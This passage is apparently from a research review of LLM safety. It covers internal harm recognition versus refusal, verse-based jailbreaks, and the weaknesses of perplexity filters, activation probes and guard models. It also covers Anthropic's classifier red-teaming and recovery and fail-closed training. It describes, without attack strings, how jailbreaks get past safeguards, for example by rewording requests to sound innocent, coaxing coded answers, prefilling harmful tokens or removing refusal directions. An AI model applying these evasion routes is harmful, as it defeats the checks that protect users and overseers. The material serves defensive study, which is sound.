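A separate experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still registering them as harmful. They fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then began to answer other harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed.

### How training links recognition to refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced how the two signals develop through a model's layers. They studied 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair was a model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot and includes safety training.

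The researchers measured the residual stream, a running total of activations at each token to which every layer adds two updates. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The other comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at that token. They trained probes to tell harmful from harmless requests using each update. To measure refusal, they converted the running total into next-token scores before and after each update, as if the model had to answer at that point, and computed

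R = log Σ e^(scores of refusing tokens) − log Σ e^(scores of complying tokens)

For example, an update that raises R from 1 to 3 multiplies the odds of a refusing token over a complying one by e², or about 7.4. The researchers call the change in R "refusal writing". They subtracted its average for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones so that a general tendency to refuse would not count.

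Harmfulness was already readable before post-training, and post-training did not systematically make it more readable. The MLPs' refusal writing, however, increased in all 18 pairs. It also moved towards the end of the network, where the last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive refusal writing, up from 23%. To check that the increase was specific to refusal, the researchers compared the MLPs' effect on refusing words with their effect on other sets of words. The effects were about the same size before post-training, but afterwards the effect on refusing words was about four times the effect on the others.

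The researchers had measured the two models in each pair at different tokens, which could have affected the comparison. The increase persisted when they used the same input and position for six of the pairs. They also changed the attention updates to shift a model's refusal score. Restoring the later MLP updates to their original values then removed much of the shift, which supports a causal path from attention through the MLPs to refusal.

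Models may learn to recognise harm mainly in pretraining, while safety training mainly links that recognition to refusal. If so, a model might recognise a harmful request written in verse, since pretraining text includes plenty of poetry, but still fail to refuse it because safety training covered little poetry. This would be mismatched generalisation in the link between recognition and refusal.

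Results for other disguised requests suggest that the link between recognition and refusal is not always the only thing that fails. Weng and colleagues compared average recognition and refusal writing for several types of jailbreak in three models. One type weakened both. Two others left recognition more intact, but refusal writing was still weak. For requests with computed suffixes, refusal writing was close to its level for plain harmful requests, and the models answered fewer of them. The researchers did not report a test on verse, so it is unclear which pattern poems would follow.

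The two papers' findings seem to conflict on harmless requests that models refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that these requests still registered as harmless at the end of the instruction, which would mean that the error lies in refusal alone. Weng and colleagues found stronger recognition of harm in such requests than in similar ones that the models answered, though weaker than in plainly harmful requests. Both findings can be true if refused harmless requests lie on the harmless side of the boundary but closer to it than the harmless requests that models answer. In that case, over-refusal starts partly in recognition, even though the requests still register as harmless.

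### What the probes leave open

A probe can separate harmful from harmless requests without using the same information the model uses. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted directions to 12 small models using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. On average, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one about 98% of the time. The result was almost the same for versions of the models whose refusal direction others had removed, as expected if recognition and refusal are separate.

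Llorente-Saguer also tried using each request's perplexity as the score. This did much worse: in every model, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one less than 78% of the time. The probes therefore detect more than how unpredictable a request is.

But the direction depended heavily on how the activations were summarised. Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from the largest activations over all the tokens of the request and another from the last token of the template. In the same layer, the two directions were about 73° apart, close to perpendicular, yet both separated the two groups very well. This weakens one of Zhao and colleagues' arguments, that the harmfulness and refusal directions must work differently because their cosine similarity was low (about 0.1 in Llama 2). Two nearly perpendicular directions may still reflect one underlying feature. The reply-inversion test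 is therefore stronger evidence for separate representations than the angle is.

A probe may also learn an irrelevant difference between datasets. In Llorente-Saguer's data before cleaning, all the harmful requests from AdvBench ended in a full stop, while almost none of the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, had final punctuation. Punctuation alone therefore separated the two sets almost perfectly. Zhao and colleagues drew on the same two collections, so a similar difference might have helped separate their clusters, although a full stop would hardly explain why steering reversed a model's answer about harm. The risk is greater with poems, because a probe trained on harmful verse and harmless prose could learn to detect line breaks.

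### What attention to poems showed

To study how a model processes verse, Sorokoletova and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B their prose requests and the poems made from them, then recorded how strongly each of the first 50 tokens of the answer attended to each token of the prompt. The model computes attention in many parallel units called heads, and the researchers kept only the strongest head's value for each prompt token. They averaged these values within each combination of three stages of the answer, four groups of layers and six types of prompt token, such as figurative language, punctuation and the harmful request itself, which gave 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 features per prompt.

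A linear probe on these features distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Separate probes predicted whether the answer would be safe or unsafe with only 67.3% accuracy for prose and 65.8% for verse. Always guessing "safe" would have been right 50% of the time for prose, where the researchers balanced the two outcomes, and 53% of the time for verse. More flexible classifiers did no better.

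The first result shows that the model clearly processed poems differently from prose, which rules out the explanation that it failed to recognise the form. But the difference may be partly trivial. Punctuation, which included line breaks, was the most useful type of token for telling the two apart. The poems were also much longer than the prose. Each head's attention weights add up to 1, so a token in a longer prompt tends to receive less attention. A probe could use this to separate poems from prose without detecting anything poetic.

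The second result does not show that the model failed to recognise harm in the poems. All the prompts were harmful, and the probes predicted whether the answer would be safe, not whether the request was harmful. If harm had registered equally strongly in every poem and something else had decided whether the model refused, the harm signal would have been the same for safe and unsafe answers, so it could not have helped a probe tell them apart. The same would have been true if harm had registered in none of the poems. To measure recognition, the researchers would have needed harmless poems for comparison. Their conclusion that the processing of verse is "largely independent of harmful-content detection" therefore goes further than the experiment supports.

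The features also leave out a lot. Attention weights show how much the model draws on each token, but not what information it takes. They therefore miss the updates that attention adds to the residual stream, where Weng and colleagues found their early signal of harm. Sorokoletova and colleagues also averaged 33 of the model's 40 layers into a single group. They acknowledge that averaging loses detail and that they did not examine the MLPs or the residual stream. By the fiftieth token of an answer, it is usually obvious whether the model is refusing, so an accuracy of about 66% suggests that the features miss much of what distinguishes the two outcomes.

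They studied only one model, with its reasoning mode switched off. In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which might help it work out the request in a poem. Weng and colleagues studied six Qwen models that can do this. Harmfulness stayed readable throughout the reasoning, but strong refusal writing appeared only at the start of the answer, as it did with reasoning switched off. Their experiments did not test whether reasoning helps a model recognise harm in verse.

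No published study appears to have compared harmful and harmless poems in the residual stream. Llorente-Saguer lists stylistically varied requests as untested, and Sorokoletova and colleagues leave steering on verse to future work. A good experiment would write harmful and harmless requests in both prose and verse, then compute the harmfulness direction from the prose alone. If harmful poems that the model answered scored high on that direction, the model had represented the harm without refusing. If they scored low, the researchers could compute a new direction from other poems. If that direction separated harmful verse from harmless verse, the model had represented the harm in a form that the prose direction missed. Steering could then test whether strengthening the signal restored refusals.

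### Better recognition or a stronger link

If the model does not recognise harm in a request written in verse, developers need to improve that recognition, for example by training the model on harmful and harmless requests in many styles. If the model recognises the harm but still does not refuse, developers should train it to refuse such requests or use the internal harm signal to block the answer directly.

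Strengthening the link is a poor remedy for weak recognition. In the invented example at the start of this section, doubling k from 2 to 4 raises the chance of refusing a reworded request with r = 1 from 27% to 73%. But a harmless question that looks harmful might also have r = 1, and the model would refuse it just as often. Weng and colleagues found that recognition is raised when models refuse harmless requests, which suggests that this risk is real.

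The researchers also tried a fix that uses both signals. Before the model answers, a classifier reads its activations and chooses whether to add a reminder to be safe, helpful or both. Across eight models, they averaged three error rates: answers to jailbreaks that had worked before, refusals of ordinary requests, and refusals of harmless requests that the models had previously refused. The average was 61.6% without reminders. It fell to 38.1% when the classifier used the recognition signal alone, 35.0% when it used the refusal-writing signal alone and 30.3% when it used both. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because many of the test prompts were ones the models had already got wrong. With both signals, 35% of the jailbreaks still worked, and the models still refused 56% of the harmless requests they had refused before.

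## Tests of guard models, probes and perplexity filters

A separate detector can stop a harmful answer that the model would otherwise give, unless the rewording also causes the detector to miss it. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

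### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects a prompt for being improbable, which makes it the most direct use of next-token prediction in a safeguard. Researchers proposed it as a defence against computed suffixes, which often look like random characters. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes two versions. The plain version measures the perplexity of the whole prompt, while the windowed version measures it over short stretches, such as ten tokens at a time, and uses the highest value.

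Suppose a prompt contains 90 ordinary tokens with an average surprisal of 4 bits and 10 tokens of gibberish with an average of 15 bits. The average over the whole prompt is 5.1 bits, which is a perplexity of about 34, so a plain filter with a limit of 100 would let the prompt through. The gibberish alone has a perplexity of 2¹⁵, or 32,768, so a windowed filter would catch it.

The researchers set the filter's limit at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful prompts, so none of those prompts could trigger it. The filter was meant only to catch text that does not read like natural language.

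Perplexity filters work well against garbled attack text but miss fluent attacks. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), garbled suffixes had a median perplexity of 29,885, and a perplexity filter made most of them useless. Fluent suffixes had a median of 23, and such filters missed them. In *AutoDAN* (2023), fluent attack text had a perplexity of 12, while the median for normal user prompts was 126. To bring the attack success rate below 60%, the filter would have had to reject more than 90% of the normal prompts.

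Researchers found the same pattern before chatbots were common. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020), a filter removed nonsensical attack text with few or no false positives. On two datasets, however, it could remove most of the natural-sounding attack text only by also discarding about 85% to 90% of the real text.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports newer results on how well perplexity distinguishes clean documents from hostile ones planted among those a chatbot looks up. It uses the AUC, which is the probability that a random hostile document has a higher perplexity than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.548 and 0.760 on two sets of general questions and 0.197 on a set of financial questions, where the hostile documents were usually more fluent than the clean ones.

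Harmless text can also be improbable. The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) reports Alon and Kamfonas's finding that relying on perplexity alone can produce a high false-positive rate. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a team at Google warned that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and could cause many false positives. However, the filter needs little extra computation, since the model calculates the probabilities anyway.

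A perplexity limit chosen for one system may also be useless in another. The limit of 106 in *DecipherGuard* would have rejected more than half of the normal prompts in *AutoDAN*, because their median perplexity was 126. Perplexity depends on the model that measures it as well as on the text, so an operator has to set the limit again for each system.

None of these tests used verse. A filter that rejected improbable poems would flag a harmless sonnet as readily as a harmful one, because high perplexity can indicate that a request is unusual but not what the person intends. The results also fit poorly with the idea that unpredictability hides harmful intent, since the successful attacks evaded these filters by using predictable text.

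### Probes that learned the wrong pattern

A probe reads the answering model's activations, which can carry much more information than a single perplexity score. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes use that information to detect harm. They trained probes on the activations at the last token of the request in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined one collection of harmful requests with one of harmless requests.

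The probes were more than 98% accurate when the test requests came from the same collections as the training requests. On new collections, they classified 79% to 95% of the harmless requests correctly but flagged only 0% to 43% of the harmful ones. A much simpler classifier that counted words and short phrases also scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar collections. A detector can therefore do well on these test sets from wording alone, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words.

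To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers made "cleaned" versions of four collections of harmful requests. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words with harmless ones but kept the grammar and length the same. A question about robbing a bank might become one about painting a bank. A probe that detected harm should have let these harmless requests through.

The probes' accuracy fell from about 99–100% on the originals to 8–37% on the cleaned versions, which means they flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless requests as harmful. The paper's description is confusing because one passage treats a drop in accuracy on the cleaned data as a sign of understanding, but the later tests make sense only if "harmless" was the correct label. The drop therefore measures false alarms, while the tests on new collections measure how many harmful requests the probes missed.

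Wang and colleagues identified two patterns that the probes had learned. One was instruction format, the phrasing and sentence structure common in the harmful collections. When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned requests to change their format but not their harmless content, the probes' accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The other pattern was trigger words, vocabulary that often accompanies harmful requests. On harmless questions with alarming words, the probes had false-positive rates of 40% to 80%.

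The paraphrasing test is good evidence that wording affected the verdicts, but paraphrasing may have changed more than the format. Swapping single words can produce strange sentences (one of the paper's examples is about how to "make a bread"), which a paraphrase might make sound natural again. The training data may also have contained shortcuts, such as the difference in final punctuation that Llorente-Saguer found between AdvBench and Alpaca, two of the collections the team used.

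The probes may therefore fail because of how researchers train them, not because of what the activations contain. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. But the team asked only about the original requests, so the models might also have failed on the cleaned ones. Neither the layer nor instruction tuning made much difference to the probes' failure on new collections.

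### Probes compared with the model's own refusals

A probe is only worth adding if it catches requests that the answering model would not have refused anyway. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested whether 38 detectors that read activations could do this on 15 open models. One detector was Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues built from their harmfulness score. The test requests, both harmful and harmless, had new wording, a persuasive framing or a jailbreak-style wrapper.

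When applied to activations at the end of the user's instruction, Latent Guard ranked requests by harm less well than a classifier based on weighted word counts, in every model. Better probes at the same position only matched sentence-embedding classifiers trained on the same examples. Sentence embeddings are numerical summaries of a text produced by a separate, smaller model. On reworded requests, the probes therefore had no clear advantage over classifiers that used only the text.

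The detectors did better when they read the activations just before the reply. To make the comparison with refusals fair, Mishra and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. At those thresholds, detectors reading from the best position caught 44% of the harmful requests, while the models refused 32%.

The 44% is the sum of two parts:

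share caught = (share refused × detection rate among refused) + (share answered × detection rate among answered)

For example, a hypothetical detector that flagged 85% of the refused requests and 25% of the answered ones would catch 0.32 × 0.85 + 0.68 × 0.25, or about 44%. Any gain over the model's own refusals has to come from the flagged requests that were counted as answered. The researchers found that many of the replies to these requests were not real answers. They had counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which missed replies that hedged, removed the harmful content or refused in other words. Part of the gain therefore came from refusals that the count had missed.

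Mishra and colleagues also compared pairs of models on requests that one refused and the other answered. Scores taken at the end of the instruction mostly reflected the harm in the request and gave little indication of which model had refused, while scores taken just before the reply tracked each model's refusals. The detectors that used these later scores were more accurate but depended more on whether the model refused, so they are likely to miss the requests that matter most, those that the model shows no tendency to refuse.

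Guard models may have the same problem even though they are separate from the answering model. Mishra and colleagues report that Karne (2026) found that guard models and internal monitors flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Karne attributed this to explicit requests being easier for both the answering model and these safeguards to recognise. If so, rewording a request to be less explicit could weaken several safeguards at once.

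### Guard models on unfamiliar requests

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The new prompts mostly presented requests as business or research questions. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate guard on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Young concluded that every guard generalised poorly, though to different degrees.

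These accuracies are not directly comparable, because the two sets contain different mixtures. By Young's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard that labelled everything safe would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, although its ability to detect harm would be zero in both. The paper's overall figures for harmful prompts make it possible to work out the detection rates approximately:

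| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful public prompts flagged | Harmful new prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
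| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts, from a guard classifying none correctly to classifying all ten correctly. The three guards that detected the most harmful prompts in the public set did become much worse at detecting them in the new set. The other three had low detection rates on both sets, and most or all of their apparent decline in accuracy came from the sets' different mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, lost 26 points of accuracy with no clear loss of detection.

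Young suggested that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledged that the study could not prove this. The new prompts also covered different requests, so the drop does not measure the effect of style the way a paired comparison would. Some of the labels are debatable too. One printed example asks what protects an organisation against social engineering, which is a reasonable question for someone trying to prevent fraud, so a guard that let it through may have been right.

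Two of the guards answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict on it in about 11% and 14% of cases. Young suggested that these guards had retained this behavior from the chat models they were built from. An operator whose software expects a label would need to decide in advance how to handle a response without one.

### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

In most test sets, at least about half the requests are harmful, but real users seldom ask for anything dangerous. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its detector flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. On a test set split evenly between the two, the detector would be 97% accurate. On the company's requests, it would flag 95 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one in 106 flags would be correct.

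Now suppose that people reword all the harmful requests and that detection falls to 50%. The company loosens the threshold until the false-positive rate reaches 5%, which in this example brings detection back up to 80%:

| Situation | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| Reworded, same threshold | 50 | 9,999 | 1 in 201 |
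| Reworded, looser threshold | 80 | 49,995 | 1 in 626 |

The looser threshold catches 30 more harmful requests and flags 39,996 more harmless ones, or about 1,333 for each additional harmful request caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged requests. Refusing 50,000 ordinary users is a serious problem, but sending their requests to a second, more careful detector may be acceptable.

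The guards in Young's study would produce even more false alarms at these thresholds. Young found that Qwen3Guard-8B wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless prompts, or about 88,000 per million. Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged 2.7%, but it missed most of the harmful prompts.

### Training on varied styles and languages

The probes in *False Sense of Security* learned from a few hundred requests in a narrow range of styles. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic deliberately used much more varied data in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It covered subjects such as chemical weapons, along with related but harmless topics such as school chemistry.

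A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The team then translated and paraphrased them, changed the accompanying instructions and applied known jailbreak methods, often several at a time. Another model generated new attacks, and the team added ordinary harmless requests to limit false alarms. They used this data to train one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer while the model was writing it.

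Classifiers generally became better at catching jailbreaks as the researchers added more kinds of variation or more examples to the training data, or used a larger underlying model. Larger models also had a smaller performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar requests when classifying inputs. This fits mismatched generalisation, since broader training coverage led to fewer failures.

To test an early version, the company invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would work on most of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered rewards of up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. In some of the higher-scoring reports, participants had reworded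 a question until it sounded innocent. Sharma and colleagues thought the grading often overrated the resulting answers, which could be technically detailed but of little real use.

The early version was too strict for public use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, though it refused noticeably more harmless chemistry questions than that rate suggests. It increased computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, including some that used methods absent from its training, while the model alone blocked 14%. The strong result against human testers and the low rate of false refusals therefore come from different versions.

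*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, also found that probes need varied training data. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose 50 harmful tokens in a text of 10,000 each score 4 and the rest each score −1. The average is (50 × 4 − 9,950)/10,000, or −0.975, which looks harmless, but the highest score is still 4. The researchers designed probes that rely on the highest-scoring parts of a text, and found that probes needed both a better design and more varied training data to generalise well.

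Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a guard model. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to the guard model. Sending 8% of prompts to the guard model gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since used such probes in public versions of Gemini. However, Kramár and colleagues said that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

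### Checking the answer

All the detectors that read only the request have to interpret a disguised request. A detector that reads the answer may not have to, because a useful answer usually states its subject. Suppose a company forbids advice on boiling eggs, and someone asks how long a golden moon in a white shell should bathe. If the chatbot replies, "Boil the egg for seven minutes," a detector can block the answer by detecting a sentence about boiling an egg, without interpreting the riddle.

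Sharma and colleagues found evidence for this advantage in a random sample of prompts from their test with human participants. The attack success rate was about 14% with trained refusal alone, 2% with the request classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The answer classifiers did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than on familiar ones. The researchers suggested that this was partly because a request can take a form that is new to the request classifier and still lead to an ordinary-looking answer. They also suggested that some of the unfamiliar jailbreaks made the model produce poorer answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

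Independent evidence comes from *Logit-Gap Steering*, which used Llama Guard 3 to check the answers of 13 models. The guard cut the success rates of three kinds of attack from 54–77% to 6–18%. Fluent wording had helped attacks get past a perplexity filter, but it gave them no such advantage against a guard that checked the answers.

The poetry study also offers indirect support, because language models judged the chatbots' answers. The same judges, placed between the chatbot and the user, could have blocked every answer the study counted as unsafe. But Bisconti and colleagues did not measure how often the judges would flag ordinary conversations, and running three large models on every answer would be expensive.

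Checking the answer also has weaknesses. A chatbot usually shows its answer as it writes, so harmful information can appear before the classifier stops it. Sharma and colleagues found that this happened in 117 of 10,000 test jailbreak attempts (1.17%). Guards can also be sensitive to how an answer is worded, a problem that *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) addresses. A poem in reply to a poem could therefore be harder to judge than a plain list of steps.

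The user can also ask the model to disguise its answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that people had got past the 2025 system by having the model answer in coded or metaphorical language, which seemed harmless to a classifier that could not see the request. Such methods can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% and 32% under two methods that split up the request and disguised the answer. The size of the loss varied, and the researchers expected attackers to find methods that weaken the model less.

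### Reading the request and answer together

The 2026 system therefore uses exchange classifiers, which read the answer together with the request. In the egg example, the reply "Let the moon bathe for seven minutes" looks harmless on its own, but an exchange classifier can use the riddle to interpret it. The first exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the 2025 design. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced this by adding a first stage that needs less compute, initially a smaller classifier and in the final version a probe.

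The team again paid people to attack the systems. A high-risk vulnerability was a method that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions:

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
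| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are large and clear, but the security improvement is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the rewards and questions changed between some of the tests. On the same measure, false refusals fell modestly, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the final version had a slightly higher rate than the two before it.

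No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, but one may still exist. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The final system also shows how a detector can cope when harmful requests are rare. Its probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, or 55,000 in a million, but the whole system refuses only about 500 of the million. The first stage can therefore use a loose threshold, as in the base-rate example, without refusing tens of thousands of harmless requests. A reworded harmful exchange still gets through if the second stage fails to recognise the harm.

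These classifiers are trained to detect content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the poetry study also covered subjects such as privacy violations and sexual content. Anthropic would need another constitution and new training data to cover those subjects. Some would also be harder to define, because whether details about a person invade their privacy can depend on the conversation.

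## Experiments that change the training or the input

If models rely on surface patterns because of how developers train them, different training should make them rely on those patterns less. An experimenter can also keep the training the same and remove the unusual style from the request before the model sees it. Both kinds of experiment test the theories as well as the remedies, provided that they include styles that the training did not cover.

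### Where safety training changes a model

The term "shallow safety alignment" comes from a study of what safety training changes. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama 2 and Gemma chatbots with their base models, the versions that existed before safety training. They gave each pair of models the same 330 harmful requests together with harmful answers, which a compromised version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. At each token of the answer, they measured how far the chatbot's prediction differed from the base model's. Their measure was the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

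D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the chatbot's probability for token x, Q(x) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. In the invented example below, only two tokens are possible at each position, one that refuses and one that complies:

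| Position | Chatbot (refuse, comply) | Base model (refuse, comply) | Calculation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln (1/9) | 1.76 nats |
| Later token | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9 | 0.005 nats |

By this measure, safety training changed the first prediction about 350 times as much as the later one. Qi and colleagues found the same general pattern in both families of models. The divergence was high over the first few tokens of the harmful answers and much lower after that.

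The divergence alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later words of a set of instructions follow largely from the earlier ones, and any two competent models might predict them similarly. But the researchers also changed the opening words of the answers. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, and the Gemma base model to 85%. When the researchers made the answers open with an apology and a refusal, the rates fell to 2% and 1%, close to those of the safety-trained chatbots. Conversely, when the chatbots' answers opened with a few tokens of harmful text, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from near zero to more than 50%.

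They also tried fine-tuning with a penalty that strongly discouraged changes to the chatbot's predictions for the first five tokens and only weakly discouraged changes to later ones. Fine-tuning the Llama 2 chatbot on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9% without the penalty, but only to 4.6% with it. Much of the chatbot's safety evidently depended on those first five predictions.

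Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data and the reward. People who write example answers refuse at the start, and nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer and then declines to finish it. Reinforcement learning rarely supplies such examples either, because it scores answers the model itself produces. Once the model opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow one.

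Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* that training usually penalises drift from the original model, which favours a small change at the start of a response over a large change throughout. They also tested the Llama 2 chatbot on 50 plain harmful requests. Every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

### Training a model to recover

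Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the alignment by writing the examples that people never write. Each of their 256 safety examples contained a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training steps the model learned to refuse at once. In the other half it received the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to break off and refuse. To keep the model useful, the researchers also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers. The training minimised

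L = 0.2 × (loss on refusing) + 0.8 × (loss on ordinary answers)

The results for the Llama 2 chatbot were as follows:

| Test | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computed suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Computed suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

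After the training, the model also diverged more from the base model at later tokens, so the original chatbot's low divergence there was not inevitable. The model lost little quality on ordinary instructions. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training.

None of these tests rewords the request. They interfere with the opening of the answer, add a string to the prompt or change how the program draws tokens, so they give no direct evidence about verse. Shallowness in the answer is also a different fault from reliance on surface cues in the request. One can see the difference by splitting the chance of a harmful answer in two:

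chance of a harmful answer = chance of beginning to comply × chance of continuing

In these invented cases, a chatbot receives the same harmful request in prose and in verse:

| Case | Begins to comply | Continues | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 2% | 95% | 1.9% |
| Verse | 45% | 95% | 42.8% |
| Verse, after training that teaches recovery | 45% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Verse, after training that improves recognition | 5% | 95% | 4.8% |

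Shallow alignment explains why the model does not recover once it has begun to comply (the 95%), but not why verse makes it begin. Reliance on surface cues could explain that, as could any of the other theories about the request.

Recovery training might still help against verse, because a model that has learned to stop could do so once the subject hidden by the poem appears in its own answer. However, the training examples pair harmful text with harmful requests in plain language. A model that has read a poem as harmless fiction might not stop after the first lines of its answer, and its chance of continuing would then stay near 95%.

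### Several refusal features instead of one

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, retested recovery training on five open models and proposed a different remedy. A system is fail-closed if a fault leaves it shut, like a gas valve that closes when the power goes out. They argue that refusal in current models is fail-open, because removing one refusal direction from the activations was enough to make four models answer harmful requests. Six kinds of jailbreak also weakened that direction, by up to 83%.

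The method trains a model to refuse in several ways, each of which should work without the others. The researchers find a direction in the activations that controls refusal, remove it while the model processes harmful requests, and train the model to refuse anyway. Suppose the activations at a token were only two numbers, (3, 4), and the refusal direction was (1, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 4), so the model has to learn to refuse using the second number. In the next round, the researchers find a new direction and remove it along with the old one, and they repeat this for ten rounds. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which leaves room for many directions.

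The redundancy seems real. Removing all ten directions from the trained Llama 3 8B raised its ASR on plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, each round of training had removed only the latest direction, so the model could still use the earlier ones. Removing all ten from that model raised the ASR to 97%. The count of ten is inflated, though, because the last five directions were hardly active on any prompts.

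Averaging the paper's results over the five models gives these rates:

| | Original models | Recovery training | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, average of six jailbreak methods | 28.4% | 11.1% | 1.6% |
| ASR, requests that a program rewrote repeatedly | 23.9% | 12.1% | 2.3% |
| Harmless questions that look harmful, answered | 92.4% | 58.8% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary instructions, answered | 98.4% | 96.8% | 97.5% |

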